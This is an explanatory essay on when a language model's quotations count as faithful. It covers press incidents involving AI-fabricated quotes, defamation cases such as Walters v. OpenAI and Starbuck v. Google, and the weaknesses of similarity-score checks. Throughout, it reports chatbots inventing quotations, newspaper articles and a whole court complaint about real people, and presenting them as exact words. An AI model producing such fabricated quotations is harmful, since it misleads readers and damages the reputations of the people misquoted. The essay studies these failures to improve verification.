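# What counts as a faithful quotation when language models reproduce sources

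## Quotation, paraphrase and how a language model produces a quote

A direct quotation gives a speaker's or writer's own words, usually between quotation marks. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write quotations in answers about the news, summaries of long documents and research notes. The quoted words often differ from those in the source, sometimes trivially and sometimes in ways that change what the source said. The US Supreme Court dealt with the same problem in a journalist's work in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), where it treated an altered quotation as false only where the alteration materially changes the meaning. The question here is which differences make a model's quotation unfaithful, and whether the court's answer also works for models.

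In April 2026 the New York Times published an article on how Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority government. Several Conservative members of parliament had switched to his Liberals, and the article quoted the Conservative opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, criticising them in a March speech. It reported that he called them "turncoats" and said that anyone among them with a "shred of integrity left" should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". Poilievre never said this. Cyca (2026) recounts in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* that a reader went through the March speeches, could not find the line, and asked the reporter about it the day after publication. The paper corrected the article on 1 May, replacing the line with Poilievre's remark in an April speech that when a member "goes back on the word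 they made to their constituents and switches parties", those constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out".

The two versions differ in substance, though a hurried reader might take the first for a blunter form of the second because both condemn floor-crossing. The invented version has Poilievre demanding that the defectors resign at once and of their own accord, while in the real one he proposes a new power for voters and introduces it as his personal opinion. The invented version also calls the defectors turncoats. Poilievre did not do so in the April speech, according to the editors' note on the correction, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces.

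A spokesperson for the paper told Cyca that the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like transcribed quotes. The published line was a summary of his comments, "incorrectly rendered as a transcript". The paper has not named the tool or said which passage it was summarising, so the April remark that replaced the false quotation may not be its source.

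### Kinds of quotation

A direct quotation must be *verbatim*, meaning that it gives the source's exact words in the same order. A *partial quotation* is a fragment that must also be verbatim but sits within the writer's own sentence, as when a reporter writes that a minister called a deal "balanced and fair". A *paraphrase* restates the source in other words, without quotation marks, and must preserve only the meaning.

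Two other kinds of quotation do not give the source's own wording. A *paraphrase in quotation marks* presents a restatement as if it were the source's exact words. A *fabricated quotation* corresponds to no passage in the source.

News organisations mostly ask for exact quotation, but some state the rule less precisely than others. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, requires both full and partial quotations to match the words of the cited source exactly. Ken Fisher, editor-in-chief of the technology site Ars Technica, wrote in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that direct quotations "must always reflect what a source actually said". He surely meant the exact words, but a good paraphrase also reflects what a source said, so his rule, taken literally, would allow a paraphrase in quotation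 marks.

Fisher was retracting an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain widely used plotting software. Shambaugh had blogged about an AI agent that apparently published an attack on him after he rejected its code. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* (2026), the Ars Technica article quoted him as predicting that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". The sentence is not in his blog. Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, said he had ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. Fisher called the quotations fabricated, and Shambaugh said he had neither spoken nor written them.

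The same disagreement arose over Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, reports that NRC found dozens of false quotations in 15 of his 53 articles, and that seven of the people he had quoted denied making the statements. In his apology, *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch explained that he had worked from AI summaries of reports and had quoted people in words he should have presented as paraphrase. One of those people objected in a Columbia Journalism Review column, *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), that nobody could have paraphrased the words because they did not exist. The freelancer who uncovered the problem could not find them in the project Vandermeersch was writing about, or anywhere else.

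The columnist has the stronger argument. Writers explaining a bad quotation have a reason to call it a paraphrase, because the word is kinder, but a paraphrase has to restate something. A quotation is a paraphrase in quotation marks only if someone can point to the sentences it restates. Otherwise it is fabricated, however well it fits the person's general views. The Poilievre line is hard to classify because the editors described it as a summary of his views about Canadian politics, which might mean a condensed part of one speech or a general impression not based on any particular passage.

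### How a model writes a quotation

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) for the token at position *t*. The surrounding program picks one token, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This continues until the model produces a token that marks the end.

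Suppose a model is continuing a text in which Poilievre has attacked the defectors in a March speech. An opening quotation mark is a likely next token, because news stories often continue that way. After the mark, the likely tokens are those that tend to follow it in such stories, which here means something short and angry in a politician's voice. If the model has the transcript to draw on, his actual words become more probable. Without a transcript, the model can still produce a quote, because some token is always the most likely. The quotation mark affects the style of what follows, but by default it does not make the model copy from a source. The finished text does not show which words came from a source and which came from general patterns in the language.

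Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, attributes AI "hallucinations" (plausible output with false or invented content) to next-token prediction, and argues that they will persist as long as it remains at the core of these models. That seems right about a model used on its own, but the errors need not reach a reader, since a developer can add ordinary software that looks up each quotation in its source.

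Longer quotations are less likely to be exact. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it reproduces a forty-token sentence verbatim with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. At 0.999 per token, the probability is about 0.96. Real errors are not independent, because one wrong token changes the text that the model is continuing and may lead the rest of the sentence away from the source.

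An example in the EBU and BBC report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) looks like this sort of drift. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers that four assistants gave in mid-2025, and found significant quotation errors in 12% of the answers that contained quotations. When asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, the search assistant Perplexity produced a quotation ending with "EU membership criteria remain unmet". In the source, the European Parliament had said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". Both endings follow naturally from "EU membership criteria", but Perplexity's version turns a statement about the EU's own position into a verdict on Türkiye.

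How accurately a model quotes depends largely on whether the source is in its prompt. If it isn't, the model has to quote from memory. During training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts a vast body of text better, but the model keeps no file of those texts to consult afterwards. It can usually reproduce word for word the passages that recur very often in the training text, such as the opening of the Gettysburg Address. It may retain only a trace of the topic and tone of a remark that a politician made once, and it retains nothing of a remark made after the training data ended.

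A language model is much more likely to quote a document accurately when the document is supplied in the prompt. The source's tokens are then part of the text the model is continuing, and its *attention* mechanism, which lets each prediction draw on particular earlier tokens, makes it easy to repeat them in order. Search has a similar effect, because a program finds pages and inserts passages from them into the prompt. But the model is still predicting, and a request to summarise or explain makes it more likely to reword the source.

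Edwards's mishap at Ars Technica shows how a paraphrase can emerge even when the source is at hand. According to his statement, which Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* (2026) prints in full, he first tried an AI tool meant to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's post, but it refused because the post described harassment. He then pasted the post, which was only a couple of pages long, into ChatGPT to find out why, and came away with reworded sentences that he took for the original. This is limited evidence against copying from a supplied document, because by his own account Edwards was asking ChatGPT about a refusal, and he does not say whether he or ChatGPT supplied the quotation marks.

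Search also adds a weakness, because the page it finds may be second-hand. ChatGPT told an evaluator at Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described US tariffs as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only that word in quotation marks, and the evaluator thought the mistake probably began there. If so, ChatGPT wrongly extended the quotation from one word to three.

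### The usual errors

Recurring errors in models' quotations range from light editing to invention. In the table, the examples for merged passages and the dropped qualifier are made up. The Poilievre example is from the New York Times, and the rest are from the EBU and BBC report.

| Error | In the source | Between the quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Tidied wording | "The bottom line is that our members can't …" | "Our members cannot …" |
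| Substituted synonym | "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| Two passages merged | "The scheme costs too much." Ten minutes later: "We will vote for it." | "The scheme costs too much, but we will vote for it." |
| Dropped qualifier | "The drug may help some patients." | "The drug helps patients." |
| Wrong speaker | Yulia Svyrydenko, a Ukrainian minister: "balanced and fair" | Volodymyr Zelensky: "balanced and fair" |
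| Summary in quotation marks | Poilievre's comments on floor-crossing | "resign their seats tonight …" |
| Pure invention | Nothing | "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" |

The first two rows come from a single sentence by the union leader Sharon Graham about a strike of refuse workers in Birmingham. Errors tend to occur together like this. Few people would object to "cannot" for "can't". The difference between "savage" and "drastic" matters more, because "savage" is an accusation against the employer and "drastic" hardly is. In the same quotation, Graham's "no mitigation" also became a lack of "any compensation", which is a narrower complaint.

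Several of these errors appeared in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth published in May 2026. Rosenbaum said in the acknowledgments that he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. The New York Times identified more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts it reviewed (*Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI*, 2026). Rosenbaum later put the number of faulty quotations at 26 (*I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, 2026).

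The people Rosenbaum misquoted had different complaints. Meredith Broussard had said the words in a radio interview, not in the book he cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised only the first half of his quotation, but he found all of its ideas in keeping with his work and thought the sentence would have been acceptable without the quotation marks. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejected both the words and the ideas, because the quotations had her describe emotions as reactions to truth and she holds that emotions are not reactions at all. The technology journalist Kara Swisher said that she had never said the lines attributed to her, and she also disliked the voice: "I also sound like I have a stick up my butt". A test of exact wording alone would fail both the McIntyre and Barrett quotations, although Barrett's grievance is more serious.

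Rosenbaum says the AI tools "fixed" some quotations while he was editing. That would explain McIntyre's quotation, half of which is real. It explains Swisher's less well, because by her account there was nothing to fix, and invention at the research stage seems more likely. His account of why nobody noticed is more convincing. The book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, which caught obvious errors such as dead links but missed errors in smooth prose, which next-token prediction is good at producing.

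### The legal vocabulary

US courts have long dealt with altered quotations, and readers need a few of their terms to follow the argument. *Defamation* is publishing a false statement of fact about someone that damages their reputation. Written defamation is called *libel*.

A quotation is a claim that a certain person said certain words, so it can be *false* even if its content is true. McIntyre, for example, agreed with the ideas in the sentence attributed to him but had not written it.

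Courts apply a rule of *substantial truth*, under which minor inaccuracies do not make a statement false if its gist is true. A man who spent ten months in prison for fraud cannot win a libel case against a newspaper that reported eleven, because the true figure would have hurt his reputation just as much.

How much a plaintiff must prove about the publisher's state of mind depends on who the plaintiff is. A *public figure* is someone who has general fame or influence, or who has stepped into a particular public controversy to affect its outcome. A party leader is an easy case because the same rule covers holders of public office. Shambaugh would be a harder case because he was a volunteer, and few people outside his field had heard of him until he wrote about the attack on him.

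Public officials and public figures must prove *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite is not required. A publisher is reckless if they had serious doubts about the statement and published it anyway. A reporter who trusts an AI tool and never checks its output is careless, but not reckless if they suspected nothing. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

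Courts made many of the important rulings on quotations before any trial, when deciding motions for *summary judgment*. A court grants summary judgment, which avoids a trial, if no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence. The judge does not decide who is telling the truth, and reads disputed evidence in favour of the party that wants the trial. So a court that refuses a publisher summary judgment has decided that a jury could find the quotation false, but not whether it was. *Masson* reached the Supreme Court this way. The justices ruled on whether a jury should hear the case, and a jury later found for the writer.

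## Does the reader take the words as exact?

A novelist can put invented speech in quotation marks without misleading anyone. An evaluator therefore has to ask whether a *reasonable reader* would take the words as exact before comparing a quotation with its source. A reasonable reader is the ordinary reader whose understanding a court uses to decide what a text conveys. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court addressed this question in Part II-B of its opinion, before considering how far a writer may change someone's words. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued the journalist Janet Malcolm over quotations that he said she had made up.

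### What quotation marks convey

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for seven of the nine justices on this point, began with the general rule that quotation marks indicate a speaker's verbatim words, not the author's paraphrase or interpretation. Quotations carry authority for that reason. They let readers judge the speaker directly, and judge whether the author's description of the speaker is fair, instead of having to trust the author.

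At least one of Malcolm's readers took her quotations as Masson's exact words. A Boston Globe reviewer found Masson arrogant and self-destructive, and insisted that this was not Malcolm's verdict, because "his own words reveal this psychological profile". If Malcolm wrote some of those words herself, the reviewer mistook her opinion of Masson for evidence about him.

Kennedy described two ways a false quotation can injure the supposed speaker. It can attribute a false factual claim to them, as when a writer invents an official's admission to a criminal conviction. Its tone, or the mere fact that the person said it, can also do harm by suggesting a trait or attitude they do not have. Time magazine quoted John Lennon in 1966 as saying of the Beatles, "We're more popular than Jesus Christ now." Had Time invented the line, Lennon could apparently have sued in California whether or not the claim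 was true. Kennedy took the same view of a passage in which Masson predicts that analysts will call him the greatest analyst who ever lived, after Freud.

Quotations that reflect badly on the speaker are also unusually easy to believe, because people seldom admit to arrogance or a crime unless the admission is true. The rules of evidence let courts hear some second-hand statements for the same reason.

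A model can do this sort of damage with a two-word quotation. In the complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Bard, then Google's chatbot, quoted him as calling the white supremacist Richard Spencer a "brilliant intellectual". Starbuck says he has never made a public statement about Spencer. Whether or not Spencer is brilliant, the quotation attributes to Starbuck an admiration that he denies feeling.

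### When readers expect less

Quotation marks have other uses, and Kennedy's main example was *Baker v. Los Angeles Herald Examiner* (1986), in which a television reviewer had printed a hypothetical conversation between a station vice president and a writer-producer. The California Supreme Court found that no reasonable reader would think the plaintiff had really made the quoted statement. Kennedy added that readers may expect less than exact words from a work that presents itself as docudrama or historical fiction, or from an author who admits to recreating conversations from memory.

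In each of these cases the reader has some way of knowing that the words may not be exact. The exception depends on that knowledge, not on how the author came up with the words. A memoirist who reconstructs a conversation changes what the reader expects only if they admit it.

Neither Malcolm nor her publishers gave any such clue that the quotations were anything but real conversation. Her work was nonfiction based on many interviews, it quoted Masson at length, and it first appeared in The New Yorker, which had a reputation for scrupulous accuracy. On these facts, Kennedy held only that a jury could find that a reasonable reader would take the quotations as "nearly verbatim", and he left Malcolm free to argue otherwise at trial.

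Readers take quoted speech as nearly exact, since few imagine that people talk in the clean sentences of a magazine profile. When a model quotes a written source, such as a web page or a court judgment, it has no speech to transcribe, so readers have little reason to expect anything other than an exact copy.

### The same cues in a model's answer

When a chatbot answers a factual question with a quotation, a named speaker and a link, its readers have most of the cues that Malcolm's readers had. The answer is nonfiction, nothing marks the quotation as a rhetorical device, and the link suggests that the words appear on the linked page. The link adds authority even if nobody clicks it. Starbuck alleges that when he asked Bard for its sources on Spencer, some of the links it gave were dead and others led to pages without the material.

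Reputation is the only cue that favours the chatbot's developer, because no chatbot is known for accuracy as The New Yorker was in 1983. But chatbots usually attribute their quotations to another source, such as Reuters, which a reader may trust even if they doubt the chatbot.

Like a memoirist, a model may quote from memory. Developers could have it disclose this, for example by noting that the wording may be off, and a reasonable reader would then expect only the gist. But a quotation from memory usually looks exactly like one copied from a page, so the reader will take the words as exact.

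A user who asks for a summary expects new wording, and so doesn't take unquoted words in it as exact. Quotation marks inside a summary are a stronger signal than usual, because they set some words apart from the rewording around them. A text can also offer exact words without quotation marks, as a transcript or the "full text" of a document does. The AI tool that misled the New York Times about Pierre Poilievre returned what looked like transcribed quotes, and few formats give a reader more reason to expect the speaker's own words.

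Translated quotations are harder to judge, and *Masson* does not settle how to treat them. (Kennedy mentions "translation between two media", but he means from speech to print.) A reader who knows that a minister spoke in Ukrainian cannot expect her exact words in English, but can still expect the English to closely follow a particular sentence she said in Ukrainian. Neither a summary of her views in quotation marks nor an invented quotation meets that expectation, just as neither would if no translation were involved.

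This works only if the reader knows about the translation. Newspaper readers can often guess from the speaker's nationality, but a chatbot's user may have no idea, because a model can read a source in one language and answer in another without indicating the change. The problem is worst when a quotation is translated out of the speaker's language and back again. Suppose a British minister says, "We will not rush this." A German newspaper prints "Wir werden nichts überstürzen", and a model that finds only the German article writes in English that the minister said, "We won't do anything hasty." Both translations are decent, but an English reader will wrongly take an English speaker's quoted words as exact. Either noting that the quotation is translated from German or removing the quotation marks would fix the problem.

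Writers use *scare quotes* to distance themselves from a word. These marks don't attribute the word to a speaker, so a model that writes about a "miracle" diet is not claiming to reproduce anyone's exact words. But the marks can be ambiguous near a named person. If a model writes that the minister defended her "reform", either she used the word or the model is casting doubt on it. Many readers will assume that she used it, so an evaluator should check whether she did.

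Role-play is the closest case to *Baker*. A user who asks for an argument between Abraham Lincoln and a modern senator about space travel knows that the lines are invented because they asked for them. But the sign that they are invented is in the request, not the answer. If someone pastes the senator's half into an article or posts a screenshot of it, new readers see an ordinary quotation from a living politician. Whether a quotation misleads can therefore depend on which reader the evaluator considers, a point that a Georgia court later strongly emphasized.

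### Volokh's newspaper quotations

The law professor Eugene Volokh noticed early on the effect of quotation marks in a chatbot's answers. In March 2023, as he recounted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, he asked ChatGPT what a man he calls R.R. had been accused of. Volokh and a co-author had in fact publicly accused R.R. of a scheme to obtain court orders by fraud, but ChatGPT added that R.R. had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in 2019. When Volokh asked for its source, ChatGPT changed the year of the plea to 2018 and added a count of identity theft.

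When Volokh then asked ChatGPT to quote the sources, it produced three dated quotations about the plea, from the Guardian, Reuters and the Washington Post. Asked for more of the Reuters story, it produced a paragraph that included a sentencing date. Volokh could find no trace of the quotations or of any prosecution. He had been using GPT-3.5, but the newer GPT-4 made similar errors. When he asked it for newspaper articles, with quotes, about six real crimes by real law professors, at least four of the six appeared to be bogus. One included a quotation from a US attorney.

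He wrote that he would have expected the developers to program a check that anything in quotation marks was a real quote. He argued that without one, the output was especially likely to deceive people and damage reputations, and that users might trust it because of the quotes.

Volokh had no data on how readers react, and the models he tried are long out of date, but his argument still seems right. It rests on the same idea as Kennedy's account of authority. Malcolm quoted the man who later sued her, so the words could work as a confession, whereas ChatGPT quoted newspapers about R.R., and its quotations worked because readers believe Reuters. ChatGPT produced them when a sceptical user was trying to check the original claim. Volokh went on to look for the articles, but a less persistent user might have accepted the quotations as confirmation.

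### Walters v. OpenAI

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over an exchange that took place less than two months later. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, wanted a summary of a complaint the foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the text and got an accurate summary. In a new chat, he pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but later in the same chat it produced a summary in which Walters was the defendant, accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

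Riehl also asked for the complaint's entire text. According to Walters' allegations, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, ChatGPT made up all of it, including the case number. This was in effect a very long fabricated quotation.

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. She found that Walters could not show fault on OpenAI's part and that he could not recover damages. Either finding would have ended the case. She also held that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, that depends on whether people could have "reasonably understood" a statement as describing actual facts about the plaintiff, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025). Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl "would not have believed the output was stating 'actual facts'" without trying to verify it, a passage the law professor Eric Goldman quotes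 in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

Her reasons concerned both OpenAI's warnings and what Riehl himself knew. OpenAI's terms of use cautioned that output might be inaccurate, and a line directly below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses". The media law scholar Clay Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, quotes another reason from the order: ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation filed the complaint. Riehl also had the real complaint, and he established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

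Unlike Riehl, most people who ask a chatbot about a document don't already have it or sit on the board of the organisation that wrote it. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited insights, and he points out that lawsuits of this kind would be over if disclaimers alone defeated liability. The ruling also depended on whether Riehl could have believed an accusation, which is a different question from whether he would take quoted words as exact.

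### Can a general warning cancel the quotation marks?

OpenAI argued that the warnings "laced throughout" its site meant no reasonable person could take the output as fact. The argument has some merit, since Kennedy accepted that an author's acknowledgment can change how people read quotations, and a line under the text box is harder to miss than a note in the front of a memoir. OpenAI's expert also said that a developer cannot feasibly monitor the accuracy of every answer as the model produces it. If so, a general warning may be the most a company can offer.

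In a brief that Law360 quotes in *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters aptly replied that OpenAI was like "the neighborhood gossip" who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it. Before the ruling, Calvert observed in another piece for AEI that, under OpenAI's position, users should treat ChatGPT's output as fiction. That would be odd, because people use ChatGPT to summarise lawsuits.

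The point about feasibility is also weaker for quotations than for facts in general. Checking whether Walters embezzled anything takes an investigation, but ordinary software can look up a quotation, at least when it has the document. Volokh asked for little more than that in 2023.

But the main problem with OpenAI's argument is that it confuses what a quotation purports to be with whether anyone should believe it. Readers learn from the memoirist's note that the quotations are reconstructions, whereas "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information" only gives them a reason to doubt what they read. A newspaper that runs a daily corrections column admits that it makes mistakes, but nobody concludes that its quotations are paraphrases. Someone who takes OpenAI's warning seriously and reads a quotation from Poilievre will think that he may not have said this, which only makes sense if the quotation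 is presented as what he said.

General warnings do not seem to stop people from taking the words as exact. OpenAI has warned about ChatGPT's errors since its first release, yet the journalists Benj Edwards and Peter Vandermeersch still published wording from AI tools as other people's own words. These cases are a biased sample, because journalists who check a quotation and discard it do not make the news. But they show that professionals who know about the problem in general can still miss a particular instance of it. Warnings may also become less effective as people rely more on chatbots. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that growing trust in AI will make it harder to assume that users discount what it produces.

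A general warning can help a company defend a libel claim, particularly when the reader knew as much as Riehl did, but it gives an evaluator no reason to stop treating a model's quotation as a claim to give the exact words. If the answer labels a particular quotation as a translation or a reconstruction, the reader knows not to take the words as exact. For a plain paraphrase, the developer would do better to have the model leave out the quotation marks.

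### Later cases

Courts have since taken up more claims about false AI output, though mostly not about invented quotations. German courts have been tougher on Google than Cason was on OpenAI. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that one court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, a ruling Google is contesting. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) counts two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. In the United States, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes the eighth and ninth AI libel claims by Volokh's count. The plaintiff says that AI products from Google and X reported a court ruling that he had committed securities fraud, when the court had found only that he failed to register an offering. He is complaining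 about an overstated summary, a kind of claim that newspapers have long had to defend against in ordinary libel cases.

Starbuck's lawsuit comes closer. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google had relied on *Walters* and on its own warnings to users. Adams replied that Cason had ruled in *Walters* after the parties had gathered evidence, whereas here there was not yet evidence of what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Delaware law also does not require proof that those people believed what they read, so a sceptical reader like Riehl would not necessarily defeat a claim there.

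Adams added that Starbuck's allegation of invented sources could support a finding of actual malice. These sources included non-existent articles that Google's models credited to outlets such as Rolling Stone. But the judge did not rule on what quotation marks in a chatbot's answer convey, and the case may end without one. Starbuck mentions the "brilliant intellectual" line only as background, and it is not among the 22 statements he is suing over.

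## Comparing the quotation with its source word by word

If a reader would take the quoted words as exact, the next step is to compare them with the source. A program can do most of this for thousands of quotations at almost no cost. But it measures how many words differ, which is a poor guide to whether the quotation keeps the source's meaning.

### The procedure

The program first has to find the quotation, which is usually the text between a pair of quotation marks. But apostrophes can look like closing marks, and a writer may split one quotation in two, as in "The scheme," she said, "costs too much." The program should also skip scare quotes. A developer can avoid most of these problems by having the model put each quotation in a fixed format, with a label for its source.

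Then the program looks for the quoted passage in the source. If the source records several speakers, it should search only the words of the person quoted. Otherwise, when a model credits Volodymyr Zelensky with the words "balanced and fair", the program will find a perfect match in an article where Yulia Svyrydenko said them. Scripture and other canonical texts exist in many versions. The first verse of Psalm 23 ends "I shall not want" in the King James Bible and "I lack nothing" in the New International Version. The program therefore needs the version named in the answer, or all the common ones if none is named.

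The next step is *normalisation*, which means removing differences of case, spacing, punctuation style or symbols before comparing the two texts. A quotation doesn't need to reproduce a web page's line breaks or footnote numbers, and it doesn't matter whether an apostrophe is curly or straight. But removing too much can erase real differences. If a program strips out every symbol, a blood pressure of "<130" becomes the same as ">130", and a dose of 1.5 mg becomes the same as 15 mg. Search software often also discards very common words, and the usual lists include "no" and "not". That does little harm when finding a passage, but a check of the wording would miss a "not" that had been dropped from the quotation.

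After normalising, the program checks whether the quotation appears in the source as an unbroken run of whole words. The words must be whole because a character match would find "able to pay its debts" inside "unable to pay its debts". If the program finds such a run, the quotation is verbatim, and any remaining doubts concern its context.

If the quotation still doesn't match its source after normalisation, the program lines up the two texts, then lists and sorts the differences. Some will be formatting differences that the normalisation missed. Others will be substituted, missing or added words, and the program can flag those most likely to matter, such as numbers, names, negations and qualifiers like "may" or "some". A person or another model then has to judge whether each flagged change alters the meaning.

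### Edit distance

The usual way to line up two texts is to compute their *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A program can count these edits in characters, tokens or words. For words, let d(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* words of the source and the first *j* words of the quotation. Turning *i* words into nothing takes *i* deletions, so d(*i*, 0) = *i*, and likewise d(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value follows from three that the program has already worked out:

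d(*i*, *j*) = min { d(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, d(*i*, *j*−1) + 1, d(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *c* }

Here *c* is 0 if source word *i* and quoted word *j* are the same, and 1 if they differ. The three options delete a source word, insert a quoted word, or pair the two words up. The program fills in a table of these values, takes the distance from the last cell, and then traces the lowest-distance path back through the table to find which words changed.

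One wrong word matters more in a quotation of five words than in one of fifty, so evaluators often convert the distance into a similarity score. For texts of *m* and *n* words:

similarity = 1 − d(*m*, *n*) / max(*m*, *n*)

Suppose a report contains the 14-word sentence "The committee found no evidence that the drug reduces mortality in patients over 65." A model quotes it but leaves out "no". The distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/14, or 0.93, even though the omission reverses the sentence's meaning.

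Another model outputs, "The committee found no proof that the drug cuts deaths among patients older than 65." It has replaced five words ("evidence", "reduces", "mortality", "in" and "over") and added "than". The distance is 6, the longer text has 15 words, and the similarity is 1 − 6/15, or 0.60. Proof is arguably a higher standard than evidence, but almost any reader would come away with the same finding about the drug. The sentence is still a paraphrase, though, and the quotation marks lead readers to expect the source's exact words.

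### Why a similarity threshold fails

A *fuzzy match* accepts any quotation whose similarity to its source reaches some threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it accepts the quotation that reverses the committee's finding and rejects the one that preserves it.

*Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026) uses this threshold to measure how accurately a small Amazon model quotes the passages it is given to answer questions from. The paper's program labels a quotation "exact" if it scores at least 0.8 against a passage, "partial" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "inaccurate" below that. The score, computed with a standard Python tool, is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. Compared with the single source sentence, the quotation without "no" scores about 0.98 and the paraphrase about 0.72, so the program would label the reversed finding "exact"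 and the harmless rewording "partial".

The program also wrongly compares the quotation with the whole passage instead of the part it came from. A perfect quotation of *q* characters from a passage of *p* characters can score at most 2*q*/(*q* + *p*), so it reaches 0.8 only if it makes up at least two-thirds of the passage. A perfect 100-character quotation from a 1,000-character passage scores at most about 0.18, so the program calls it inaccurate. Subramanian and colleagues report that 494 of their model's 1,274 quotations, or 38.8%, were accurate. That figure could be too low because the program rejects short, accurate quotations, or too high because it accepts altered ones.

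Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Dropping one word from a sentence of *n* words gives a similarity of 1 − 1/*n*, which approaches 1 as the sentence gets longer. A threshold of 0.95 would catch the missing "no" in the 14-word sentence but miss it in any sentence of 20 words or more. Even a threshold of 0.99 would miss it in sentences of 100 words or more. Short quotations have the opposite problem, because one trivial edit can make them fail. The table shows the results of applying the 0.8 threshold to the two drug quotations and two earlier examples.

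| Quotation | Distance | Similarity | Result at 0.8 | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug sentence without "no" | 1 | 0.93 | Passes | Reverses the finding |
| Drug sentence reworded | 6 | 0.60 | Fails | Wording only |
| "our members cannot", for "our members can't" | 1 | 0.67 | Fails | A tidied contraction |
| "balanced and fair", credited to Zelensky | 0 | 1.00 | Passes | Wrong speaker |

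A similarity score is still useful for finding the source passage. If the program lets the match begin and end anywhere in the document without penalty, the highest-scoring passage is usually the one the model was quoting, even after heavy rewording. The evaluator should then ignore the score and examine the differences between the quotation and that passage.

### Exact quotations in clinical answers

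Current models are good at copying from a document they have been given. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, September 2026) tested fourteen models from six companies on 222 clinical questions. The questions came from 74 subsections of four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. For each subsection, a model wrote one factual question, one about a particular patient, and one about how to discuss the subject with a patient. Two clinicians reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions produced in the same way, and together they asked for changes to only five.

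The researchers had one model select the relevant guideline sections for each question, then gave those sections to all fourteen models. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow every claim with a section's label and a short passage copied word for word from that section.

A quotation could pass the verbatim check in three ways:

- **Exact:** it matches the section character for character.
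- **Normalised:** it matches once the program has ignored case, spacing, styles of dash and quotation mark, the guideline's reference numbers, and list or table markup.
- **Elided:** it contains an ellipsis, and the fragments on either side appear in the section in their original order.

The rules for exact and normalised matches are sensible, but the elided rule accepts some unfaithful quotations. "The committee found … evidence that the drug reduces mortality" would pass even if the ellipsis replaced "no", because both fragments are in the source and in the right order. The rule also ignores fragments of fewer than ten characters, so a model could put an invented "strong" between two ellipses and still pass. This hardly affects the results, because elided matches made up 7.3% of citations from GPT-4.1 mini, 2.1% from GPT-5.4 mini and less than 2% from every other model.

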